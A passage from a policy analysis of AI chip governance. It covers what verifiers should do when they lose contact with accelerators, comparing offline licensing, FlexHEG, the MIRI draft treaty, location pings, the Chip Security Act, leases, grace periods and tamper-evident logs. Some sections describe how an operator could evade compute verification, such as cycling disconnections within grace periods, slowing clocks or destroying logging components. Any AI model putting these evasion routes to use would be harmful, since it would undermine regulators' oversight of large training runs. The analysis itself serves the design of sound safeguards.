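Outside measurements suggest that some clients could not tell the fault from a refusal. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that some requests timed out or produced server errors, while tests of Spotify repeatedly returned "unauthorised". ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control interpreted the blank fields to mean the user had no permissions. An attestation verifier with a similar bug could report healthy machines as failures, so a rule for missing answers would not apply.

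The outage also shows a risk of sending data to verifiers ahead of time. Service Control read its policies from a database in its own region rather than from a distant service, yet one bad update stopped every region at once. A malformed revocation list could do the same to a fleet of verifiers. Google promised to roll out such data gradually, with time to detect errors. But if a revocation list is rolled out gradually, the last verifiers to receive it will accept a revoked key for longer.

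Google also promised to check that its systems wait for random, increasing intervals before retrying, as SPIRE's agents already do. If the cluster's 12,500 servers each contacted a SPIRE server every five seconds, the normal interval, they would make 2,500 requests a second. During a long outage, the default settings lengthen the interval to about four minutes, which cuts the load to roughly 50 requests a second and gives the server a better chance of restarting.

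### Failing open on quotas and on attestation

Google's other main promise was to redesign Service Control to fail open, so that it still lets requests through if one of its checks breaks. This is sensible for quotas, because serving some excess requests does far less damage than rejecting everyone's requests throughout an outage. If a customer with a limit of 1,000 requests a minute sends 5,000 a minute during a three-hour outage, Google serves 720,000 requests too many, but it can count them afterwards and charge for them or reduce the customer's later use.

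Attestation protects against harm that is harder to undo than the harm quotas prevent, such as the release of a key to a compromised machine. An ordinary customer also has no easy way to crash Google's quota system, but someone who has tampered with a machine can often stop it from answering. Under a fail-open rule, that machine would then pass a check it was certain to fail.

Service Control handles both authorisation and quotas, but authorisation is closer to attestation than to quotas, because letting requests through without it could give strangers access to private data. Google's promise is worded broadly enough to cover every check in the system, but applying it to authorisation would be dangerous.

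Failing open can be safe at first but become unsafe as conditions change. ghoul-ssz's *Google Cloud MAJOR*, a copy of another Google report, describes an incident in July 2025 in which someone disconnected the wrong network switch and split the system that controls a Google network. The network failed open, as designed, and kept using its last map of its own connections. Then the connections changed, the map became wrong and the network began losing data. Stored attestation results can go out of date in the same way.

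### When the verifier and the operator are the same firm

In all their arrangements for their own fleets, Google and Microsoft assume that one company runs both the machines and the checks. Google decides what each machine should contain, signs the policy, operates the scheduler and suffers the consequences if a compromised machine handles customer data. It worries about attackers, including dishonest employees, but the company as a whole wants the checks to work. When a check breaks, its engineers can switch it off for an hour without anyone having to ask whether they broke it on purpose.

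A regulator could copy the technical parts, such as signed policies on each machine and revocation lists delivered in advance. It would have more trouble keeping the policies correct. Google generates a new policy after every repair or upgrade, from its own records of what the machine should contain. If the operator of the 12,500 servers replaced a part in 1 per cent of them each month, the regulator would have to confirm about four changes a day or take the operator's word for them. The operator would also still own the scheduler and could keep new revocation lists from reaching it.

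## What do proposals for governing AI chips say should happen when contact is lost?

A regulator that cannot rely on the operator's scheduler to stop a cluster needs another way to do it, or must accept that an outage will not stop the cluster. Some proposals build the shutoff into the chip, and one draft treaty gives an international coalition with inspectors on site the power to shut clusters down. The bill closest to becoming US law would only require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Most of these proposals target smuggling or secret training, not broken network links, so readers often have to infer the rule for lost contact from the rest of the design.

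### A licence that runs out

With offline licensing, a chip refuses to work unless it holds a signed, expiring permission. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. It works roughly like this:

1. The regulator signs a licence that names one chip and states how much use it allows.
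2. The operator delivers the licence to the chip, over a network or on a memory stick.
3. The chip's firmware checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the licence belongs to this chip, and confirms that the chip has not used it before.
4. The chip works and deducts its use from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the firmware disables the chip until the operator supplies a new licence.

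Petrie's design needs three hardware features, which public documentation suggests NVIDIA's H100 already has. The chip must run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, or the operator could load a version without the licence check. It must refuse older signed firmware, which would also lack the check. It also needs secure memory that keeps its contents without power, so that restarting the chip doesn't make a used licence look new.

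A cut cable has no effect on the chip while the allowance lasts. Once the allowance runs out, the chip stops, whether the regulator refused a new licence or the operator could not connect to get one. Like an expiring web certificate, an offline licence is a fail-closed rule with a delay. But here the chip enforces the expiry, so the operator cannot get around it by rewriting a scheduler. The regulator of the 100,000-accelerator cluster would gain the power to stop the chips by refusing new licences.

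A network failure need not stop the cluster even when the licences expire, because a courier could bring new ones on a memory stick. If each licence takes up 500 bytes, a full set for the cluster is 50 MB. The operator would be unable to renew only if the regulator's signing office failed.

A licence does not show what the chip has been doing, so the regulator needs other evidence, such as attestation or an inspection, to decide whether to renew. Petrie also warns that someone with physical access could defeat the firmware version by attacking the hardware, although the equipment might be expensive and the attack might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

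### Counting time or computation

A licence can expire on a date or after a certain amount of use. Expiry on a date requires a clock that the operator cannot set back, which is not among the three features Petrie lists. A chip can measure use without a clock by counting its own working cycles.

A licence measured in hours of work can outlast one with a fixed expiry date if the chip is often idle. Suppose a licence allows 720 hours of work. A chip that runs around the clock uses it up in 30 days, but a spare that runs for an hour a day can make it last almost two years. If someone steals the spare, they can use the remaining hours, and the regulator cannot cancel them remotely. A licence set to expire 30 days after issue would stop working then, wherever the chip was.

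A regulator worried about smuggling should therefore prefer an expiry date, and one worried about large training runs should prefer a limit on computation, since that is what training consumes. A computation limit is also fairer to an operator whose cluster is down for repairs, because idle chips do not use up their allowance. A chip with both a trusted clock and a counter could stop at whichever limit came first.

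### Rules that stay on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. It adds a second processor that checks the accelerator's activity against a set of rules. The processor and accelerator sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Authorised parties can sign new rules, for example to limit the size of a training run.

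FlexHEG runs its check next to the accelerator, so the check still works when the chip loses contact with the regulator. The chip continues to block forbidden work and allow everything else, which largely avoids the choice between failing open and failing closed.

A chip that has lost contact cannot receive new rules, however. If the regulator lowered the limit on training runs tenfold, an operator that had already disconnected its cluster could continue under the old limit. The signers of the rules could prevent this by giving each set an expiry date, after which the chip would refuse large jobs until it received a newer set. A disconnected chip would then stop running large jobs after a delay, as it would under an offline licence. The signers therefore have to agree on what happens when contact is lost, and they could choose differently for different kinds of work.

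FlexHEG would be harder for an operator to defeat than a firmware check, but it needs new hardware, so it would not cover chips already installed.

### Powering off when assurance runs out

The strictest rule comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

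Under Article VII of the draft, chips must be powered off if verification cannot give enough assurance that they are not doing prohibited work. This applies to more than outages. Chips would also have to be powered off if a new training method made the existing monitoring unreliable, even if every sensor still worked. The rule covers running machines as well as new ones, so the draft makes no exception for work in progress.

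The rule is this strict because a large cluster could break the ban quickly. If the 100,000 accelerators were H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The researchers also believe that a mistake could be irreversible, which would make almost any loss of computing time worth accepting.

Deciding what counts as "enough assurance" requires judgement. A two-hour camera fault in one hall might still leave enough assurance if other cameras covered the doors, but the same fault across the whole site probably would not. A regulator adopting this wording would need to decide in advance how long a gap to tolerate. Otherwise, staff would have to decide while the chips were running.

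The draft makes a long gap in contact less likely by starting with on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect them to need ongoing physical access at first, because chips do not yet have mechanisms that could replace inspectors. If the link to a distant office fails, an inspector can still look at the machines, report by telephone and watch someone cut the power. The coalition would later develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow it to inspect less often but make it rely more on the chips' signals.

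Inspectors cannot make a government comply. If a country expelled them, Article VII would require a shutdown, but nobody would be there to confirm it, and the coalition would have to resort to sanctions or disrupting the project. The draft is also far from adoption, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They offer a staged path towards it.

A less drastic response to lost contact is to use several independent sources of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The layers overlap considerably, which implies that if one stops providing information, the others should make up for it.

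A regulator that can use any one of several channels loses contact only when all of them fail, whereas a check that needs four answers from NVIDIA's attestation services fails if any one is missing. If three independent channels are each down 1 per cent of the time, all three are down together for one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. But channels in the same building are rarely independent. They may share a power supply and a network link, both of which the operator runs.

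In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues assume that the states involved are adversaries skilled at evasion, but still conclude that states could verify some agreements without speculative advances in technology. Adversaries this skilled would probably attack several channels together, which would make the half-minute figure far too optimistic.

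### Chips that answer a ping

Location checks aim to catch smuggling, and they require no power to stop anything. Brass and Aarne describe the main method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, then

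distance from the server ≤ 100 × t km.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 km of that server. The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make light travel faster, so cheating can only make the chip look further away. A smuggler who moved the chip to Shenzhen and left a relay in Singapore would add at least 26 milliseconds to the round trip. In practice, equipment and indirect routes also add delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A distance of 20 miles adds roughly a third of a millisecond to the round trip.

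The method also produces answers too imprecise to be useful. If congestion stretched the round trip to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of Singapore, which includes part of southern China. A regulator would have a valid signature but not know which country the chip was in. The sensible policy is to retry from a nearer server and count the check as unanswered only if every reply is slow.

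When a chip stops replying, these schemes call for an investigation but let the chip keep working in the meantime, so they fail open with an alarm. The alarm matters because a smuggler is likely to disconnect a chip completely. A chip in a repair shop also stops replying, so someone has to go and find out why a chip is silent.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is a US bill to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China and other restricted destinations. Earlier versions relied on location checks. In August 2025, the House Rules Committee (2025) published an amendment that would have required every covered chip to carry a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a wider choice of methods. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R.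 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists possible methods, including on-site audits, legal attestations (a company's signed statements, not proofs signed by a device) and location trackers.

The Chip Security Act addresses lost contact in its reporting section. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which requires the Commerce Department to write a reporting rule within a year of enactment. Under the rule, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, must be notified whenever a mechanism fails "to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted. The rule must allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before notification is required.

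This wording requires a report when contact with a chip is lost, even if there is no sign of smuggling. The bill introduced in May 2025 would instead have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip had been moved, changed hands or been tampered with, so lost contact alone would not have required a report.

The quoted provisions do not require the chip to stop working. BIS would have a report and could investigate, seek penalties or refuse the company's next licence. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to lead to more licence refusals, but to penalties for very few additional people or companies.

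The number of reports BIS receives would depend heavily on how long a "reasonable time" is. Suppose every accelerator in the cluster must confirm its location daily, and one in 200 misses the check because it is restarting or under repair. If operators had to report each miss immediately, BIS would receive 500 reports a day from this one site. If 95 per cent of those chips answered the next day, a two-day allowance would cut that to about 25 a day. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would require 10 more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It lists their tasks as writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, and does not mention tracing chips that stop responding.

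If Commerce chooses audits over trackers, the chips may have no ongoing contact to lose. A chip counted in January could be removed in February without anyone knowing until the next audit. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a site could hide evidence before the auditors arrived. This criticism is fair, but an auditor could reduce the risk by collecting signed evidence from each chip, because a chip borrowed to fill an empty slot would have the wrong identity.

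Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The March text gives Commerce a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version. Commerce has two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, a stronger requirement might not arrive until late 2030, and Commerce could decide against one.

### Where US policy stood in early December 2026

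Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December 2026, but its chances had improved. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to add three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 per cent.

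Before Congress acted, NVIDIA announced on 30 November that "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that buy GPUs and rent them out) would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Three days after the announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China. He presented the tool as a way to verify the identity and location of chips beyond NVIDIA's immediate customers, and accepted that not every customer or country would agree to it (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

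A manufacturer has leverage over a customer whose chips stop reporting, because the customer will want more chips. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) relays a report that NVIDIA asks neoclouds for their customer lists before it allocates any GPUs, and can reclaim chips if a data centre falls behind schedule. NVIDIA could make continued reporting another condition of supply. This would not stop chips that are already installed, but a growing cloud company might fear losing future supply more than a fine.

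A newer US rule controls who may use chips remotely. Since 19 November 2026, an overseas data centre has needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. On the scale that US export rules use, that is roughly 760 H100s. Sites already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. This rule, too, works through licences and penalties and does not depend on a signal from the chip.

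Beijing opposes the whole approach. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its reaction in July to the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill. A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips contained a way to track them or shut them down.

### The case against a power to stop chips

NVIDIA answered that suspicion in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a flaw that the owner cannot remove, and that criminals and hostile states would look for it. NVIDIA's processors run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so the damage could extend far beyond AI. Reber pointed to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government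 promoted in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it. Reber did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as a tool for wiping a lost phone.

Offline licensing avoids part of this danger because it has no "off" command. An intruder who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to unauthorised chips but could not halt anyone else's. The greater risk to operators is an intruder who disables the signing office, since every chip would then stop as its allowance ran out. The regulator could divide signing among five offices and require signatures from any three. An intruder would then need three keys to forge a licence, and two offices could fail without delaying a renewal. The scheme could exclude scanners and radar by covering only data-centre accelerators, or only clusters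 above a size limit like the one in the MIRI draft.

These measures do not protect against a fault in the licence check itself. A bug that misread a certain date would disable every chip with that firmware in the same hour. A gradual rollout would not reveal it, just as Google's gradual release did not reveal the faulty quota code that caused its cloud outage in June 2025. Reber's objection is strongest here. The best available reply is to test the firmware with its clock and counters set forward, and to give operators a second signed version to fall back on.

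Foreign customers may also refuse chips whose licences another government can let lapse, however well the chips are engineered. A hospital group or an army in a neutral country has reason to worry that a trade dispute could end its licences. Petrie replies that licensing could allow sales to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and who might then get no chips at all. This argument holds only while licensed chips are clearly better than unlicensed ones. If a buyer turns to a Chinese supplier for comparable chips, the sale is lost and the regulator can't see what the buyer is doing.

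A military or intelligence data centre may have no outside connection, so it could never answer a ping and, under a strict reading, would be permanently out of contact. The Chip Security Act allows for such sites by accepting audits in place of trackers. An offline licence also suits them, because someone can carry the file in and nothing has to come out. Licence requests would still reveal how many chips the site has and how fast it uses up its allowances, which a classified programme may not want to disclose. An agency could hide this by buying licences in bulk, but a large stock of unused licences would weaken the control. Governments would probably exempt their own classified sites from a domestic rule, and a treaty between rivals would then fail to cover the sites each side distrusts most.

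There is also disagreement about whether the mechanisms would work at scale. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that they could do the tracking, though never in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later it decided to require a tracking tool, which suggests that Foster was right about tracking in some form.

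Evidence that a chip can report its location is little evidence that it can safely disable itself. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a tracker that wrongly reports one chip in 10,000 as missing each month would lead to ten enquiries a month. A licence check with the same error rate would shut down ten working chips a month, and each shutdown could stall a site-wide training run. The shutdown mechanism also has to resist tampering by an owner who can work on the chip in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, say that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or stress-tested.

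### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Rule on lost contact | Who can stop the chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | The chip works until its allowance runs out, then disables itself | Whoever signs the licences | Published design for existing chips |
| FlexHEG | The chip keeps applying its last rules; the signers may add an expiry date | Whoever signs the rules | Published design that needs new hardware |
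| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Power off if verification cannot give enough assurance | The coalition, if the host country cooperates | Draft text without government backing |
| Six layers of verification | Implied: rely on the remaining layers | Left to the states that make the agreement | Research report; many parts unbuilt |
| Location verification | Investigate while the chip keeps working | Nobody, remotely | NVIDIA has a tool and plans to require it of some customers |
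| Chip Security Act | Report to BIS after a reasonable time for checks and repairs | Nobody, remotely; Commerce can refuse future licences | Bill before Congress in December 2026 |

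## What lies between failing open and failing closed?

An offline licence lets a chip work for a while without contact, then stops it. Engineers have built other compromises for file servers, office logins and commercial software. Some limit how long a system may run without a check, or how much it may do in that time. Others save the evidence for later, make it less likely that a check goes unanswered, or let someone authorise an exception. Their value to a regulator depends largely on how much a cluster can compute before it has to stop.

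### What a cluster can compute while nobody checks it

Suppose the 100,000 accelerators are newer than the H100 and each performs 10^15 useful operations a second. (An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14.) Together they perform 10^20 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^24 a day.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The cluster could perform that many in about 28 hours. It could reach 10^26, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models, in just under 12 days.

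| Grace period | Operations without a check | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.64 × 10^24 | 0.86 times | 0.09 times |
| 7 days | 6.05 × 10^25 | 6 times | 0.6 times |
| 30 days | 2.59 × 10^26 | 26 times | 2.6 times |

With a one-day grace period, a training run that began during the outage would stop just short of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Seven days would be enough for six runs of 10^25, and 30 days for two runs of 10^26. Even one day is too long if a run is already close to the threshold when the outage begins, since a run that had used 9 × 10^24 operations would reach 10^25 in less than three hours.

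The right length for a grace period also depends on the size of the cluster. A site with 1,000 of the same accelerators would need about 116 days to reach 10^25 operations, so a 30-day grace period would carry much less risk there. A regulator could instead set the limit in operations. If it allowed 10^24 operations without a check, the large cluster could run for 2.8 hours and the small one for 11.6 days. The regulator would have to count sites under common control together; otherwise an operator could divide one cluster into many small ones on paper.

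### Leases

A lease is a permission that lapses at a set time unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. If the server grants a computer a ten-second lease on a file, it won't let anyone change the file during that time without the computer's approval. The computer can then read its own copy without checking with the server that it is current. If the computer crashes or its cable breaks, the server cannot get its approval, but it only has to wait for the lease to run out before allowing a change.

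Longer leases need fewer renewals but make everyone wait longer after a failure. If a computer reads a file R times a second and the lease lasts t seconds, the checking traffic falls to 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be if it asked before every read. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on their system, so a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to about 10 per cent. Leases longer than ten seconds gained little, because total server traffic was already within 4.5 per cent of its level with leases that never expired.

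Even with one-hour leases, the cluster would need only about 28 renewals a second, which a verifier should be able to handle, so the main reason to grant a longer lease is to keep the cluster running through an outage.

Leases depend on clocks. A computer with a slow clock may keep using a lease after the server considers it expired, while one with a fast clock only renews sooner than it needs to. Gray and Cheriton regarded clock faults as rare, and their guarantee excludes some Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily or maliciously, so it does not cover an operator that slows its clocks on purpose.

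NVIDIA's software licensing system has a partial defence against clock tampering. According to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, the server refuses a licence if its clock and the client's differ by more than ten minutes, which guards against someone winding a clock back. Computers that have not adjusted for daylight saving time are a common cause of these refusals. The server compares the clocks only when the client requests a licence, so it would not catch an operator that slowed the clock afterwards and stayed disconnected.

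The chip can enforce a lease without knowing the date, however. Gray and Cheriton show that a lease works if the server sends the lease's duration and the clocks drift by no more than a known amount. A protected timer inside the chip could count down a seven-day lease, and an error of one part in 10,000 would add or remove about a minute. The verifier also needs a good clock. SPIFFE warns that if a server's clock is a day off, every other machine will reject the certificates it issues.

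An expired lease does not have to destroy work in progress. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* describes a Google service whose central server normally extends each program's lease by 12 seconds at a time. When a lease runs out, the program stops using its stored data and blocks new requests, but it keeps its session open for another 45 seconds. If it regains contact with the server in that time, it continues without restarting. In the same way, an accelerator with an expired lease could save its state and pause. The operator would lose computing time during the outage but keep the work already completed.

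### Grace periods on the last good result

A grace period can be for waiting, like Google's 45 seconds, or it can let a system keep working. Microsoft's *Backup authentication system* describes how this works for Entra, which many organisations use for logins. While Entra is healthy, the backup stores details of successful logins. If Entra fails, the backup renews access for people who have used the same app on the same device in the past three days.

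The backup renews existing sessions but refuses new ones. Most users should notice nothing, because renewals account for more than 90 per cent of logins, according to Microsoft's *Resilience defaults*. During an outage, the backup cannot check some conditions, such as whether a person still belongs to a certain group, so by default it relies on what was true when the session began. An administrator can turn this off for sensitive applications, in which case the backup refuses anyone whose conditions it cannot check. If the rule applies to a group, it also refuses people outside the group, because it cannot tell who the members are.

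The last good result may be out of date. An employee who lost an administrator's role shortly before the outage might keep the role's powers until Entra recovered. The backup also cannot fetch new certificate revocation lists, and it extends sessions even where an organisation requires a fresh login every hour. But it still receives commands to revoke a person's access, so an administrator can cut off someone known to be a threat.

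A person's role rarely changes within three days, but an accelerator's software can change minutes after a check. A regulator could reduce this risk by ending the grace period whenever an accelerator restarts, since new firmware normally takes effect only then. The regulator would still miss changes to programs that take effect without a restart.

Intel uses grace periods for a different purpose, to give data centres time to install security updates. Its older attestation service had one grace period for everyone, and customers disagreed about how long it should be. Under the newer system, each relying party can choose its own, either by using its old collateral until that expires, usually after 30 days, or by setting its software to ignore the expiry date.

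By default, Intel also waits six to eight weeks after disclosing a flaw before it issues new collateral, although customers can request it earlier. A relying party that used the default and then kept its old collateral for 30 days could accept machines with a publicly known flaw for about 12 weeks. Similarly, if a cluster's attestation result lasts 24 hours and the relying party allows another 24 hours of grace, the operator can go two days without a check. That is enough time for 1.7 × 10^25 operations, so a regulator should limit the total time allowed between checks.

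### Grace periods that start again

If each successful check starts a new grace period, an operator can remain disconnected almost all the time. Suppose it disconnects for the full grace period g, reconnects for a time c to pass a check, and then disconnects again. The share of time without verification is

unverified share = g / (g + c).

A cluster that alternates 24 hours disconnected with one hour connected is disconnected for 24/25 of the time, or 96 per cent. Over a 91-day quarter, it could perform about 7.5 × 10^26 operations while disconnected without ever exceeding its one-day limit. The operator might have to reload approved software before each check, but an hour could be enough for that.

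Even with a one-hour grace period, the cluster would be unverified half the time if the operator reconnected it for only an hour between gaps. The regulator could instead require a minimum connected time between gaps. To keep the unverified share to 5 per cent with a 24-hour grace period, the cluster would have to stay connected for 19 days after each full-length gap. This would be hard on an operator with an unreliable network, because two short faults in one week could break the rule.

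A cumulative allowance is simpler. The regulator could permit a total of 24 hours without verification per quarter, about 1.1 per cent of the time. The cluster could then perform at most 8.64 × 10^24 operations without verification each quarter, however the operator arranged the gaps.

The allowance should apply to any 90-day period rather than reset on a fixed date. Otherwise, an operator could use one allowance on March 31 and the next on April 1. That would give it 48 hours in a row, enough to pass the EU threshold.

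Individual chips also lose contact when they restart or go for repair, so the regulator might count lost contact in accelerator-hours. A full day for the whole cluster is 2.4 million accelerator-hours. If restarts and repairs kept one accelerator in 200 out of contact at any moment, they would use up about 1.1 million in a quarter, nearly half the allowance. The regulator could exclude chips it knew were switched off, or set the allowance higher to cover normal repairs.

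An honest operator could still use up its allowance in one long outage early in the quarter, and a brief fault later in the quarter would then stop the cluster. The regulator would need a way to restore the allowance or grant an exception.

### Restriction in steps

A system can also lose capability gradually. NVIDIA does this with vGPU, software that lets several virtual machines share a GPU. A virtual machine starts at full capability even without a licence. If it still has none after 20 minutes, its performance drops, and it drops further after 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's licensing documentation.

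According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, written for an older version, the software limits graphics on an unlicensed machine to 15 frames a second after 20 minutes and slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation, including AI. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames a second and CUDA stops working. NVIDIA's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client*, from March 2026, confirms that the newer version still disables CUDA on unlicensed machines. The restrictions end once the machine obtains a licence, according to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

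The first step warns users while they can still work, which gives them time to fix a broken connection. But the change can cause other faults, such as crashing Luxmark, a graphics benchmark, when CUDA is disabled. The countdown also begins when the virtual machine starts, so restarting it apparently gives the user another 20 minutes at full speed. A regulator would have to store the count where a restart could not erase it.

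Slowing a large cluster does little to stop a training run. Suppose the accelerators work at full speed for the first day of an outage, at half speed for the next two days and at one-tenth speed after that. In a week, they would do 2.4 days' worth of full-speed work, or 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is about a third of what they would do without the restriction. But they would reach 10^25 operations after about 32 hours, only four hours later than at full speed.

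Restricting the kind of work a cluster may do during an outage might be more effective. The regulator could forbid new training jobs, or limit how many accelerators may work together, while letting the cluster keep serving users of existing models. This would interrupt fewer people and prevent large training runs. However, enforcing the limit would require hardware such as FlexHEG.

### Evidence that arrives late

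An outage may delay evidence or prevent it from being created. If a network link breaks, the accelerators can still measure their software and sign the results, and the operator can deliver them once the link is back. If the component that signs the measurements fails, there will never be signed evidence for that period. After Phala's engineers repaired the server that lost attestation in August 2025, it could produce new attestations but not the missing ones.

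To check a gap afterwards, a regulator would need each device to keep a tamper-evident log, in which any later change is detectable. One could work as follows:

1. At fixed intervals, a protected component records the accelerator's firmware, its configuration and the amount of work it has done.
2. The component hashes this entry together with the hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry would therefore alter every hash that follows.
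3. It signs the latest hash along with a counter that can only increase.
4. The operator stores the entries and delivers them when contact returns.
5. The regulator recomputes the hashes, looks for missing counter values, and sends a new nonce for the component to sign with its current counter value.

The last step reveals whether the operator has deleted the most recent entries, because the counter would then be higher than the number on the last entry delivered. TPM security chips already combine hashes in this way to protect the start-up records that Azure checks. The entries would need little storage. If every accelerator wrote one kilobyte an hour, the whole cluster would produce 2.4 GB a day, or 72 GB in 30 days.

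The log records only what the component measures. A hash of the firmware does not show how large a training run was, so the component would also have to count operations and perhaps record which accelerators worked together. An operator could also destroy the component and report an accident, which would leave a gap in the record that the regulator could not fill.

Even a complete log may arrive too late. A regulator could use it to show that an operator had trained a forbidden model and to justify a penalty, but the operator would already have the model. Stored evidence is therefore better suited to limits that a regulator can enforce afterwards than to preventing irreversible harm.

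Stored evidence could be combined with a cumulative allowance. If the regulator later found the log from a gap intact, it could restore the hours that the gap had used up. An honest operator would then recover its allowance after a long network failure. The limit would still have to apply during the outage, because the regulator cannot know until afterwards whether the log is intact.

### More than one verifier

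A second verifier can prevent many outages. If two verifiers are each up 99.9 per cent of the time, fail independently, and can each approve a machine alone, both are down at once for about 32 seconds a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single verifier.

Shared failures undo most of this gain. If one-tenth of each verifier's downtime has a cause that stops both, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year, 100 times as long as if their failures were independent. Both might also forward GPU evidence to the same outside service, such as NVIDIA's attestation service, which could meet its 99 per cent availability target and still leave them without answers for 88 hours a year. A second verifier also doesn't help if the cluster's only network link breaks.

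SPIFFE rejects the usual practice of running several identity servers with a shared database, because corrupted data or a stolen signing key would then affect all of them. It also advises changing only one server at a time. Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* describes a backup that runs on separate cloud and network pathways, also to avoid shared failures.

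Google places Chubby's servers in different racks, according to lecture notes from Columbia University. It also stores Chubby's backups in another building, because a storage system in the same building might rely on Chubby to start, and then neither could recover without the other.

Someone also has to notice when a verifier fails. NVIDIA lets customers run up to nine licence servers, with one serving requests and the others on standby. It warns that when one server in a pair fails, the other becomes a single point of failure. If one of two verifiers failed and nobody repaired it for six months, the other would be down for an average of 4.4 hours in that time, and the cluster would have no backup.

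Backups also need regular tests. Google's engineers found that the code that moves Chubby to a new central server had many bugs, partly because it rarely ran. Microsoft tests its login backup every month, but not for every customer each time.

### Requiring several verifiers to agree

If any one verifier can approve a machine, an attacker who corrupts one can approve any machine. SPIFFE's two-server design has this weakness, since every machine accepts identities from either server. A regulator could instead run n verifiers and require approval from at least k of them. An attacker would then have to corrupt k verifiers to get a false approval, or silence n − k + 1 to block a true one. The downtimes in the table assume that each verifier is up 99.9 per cent of the time and that verifiers fail independently.

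| Approvals required | Downtime per year | Verifiers to corrupt for a false approval | Verifiers to silence to block approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 8.8 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 32 seconds | 1 | 2 |
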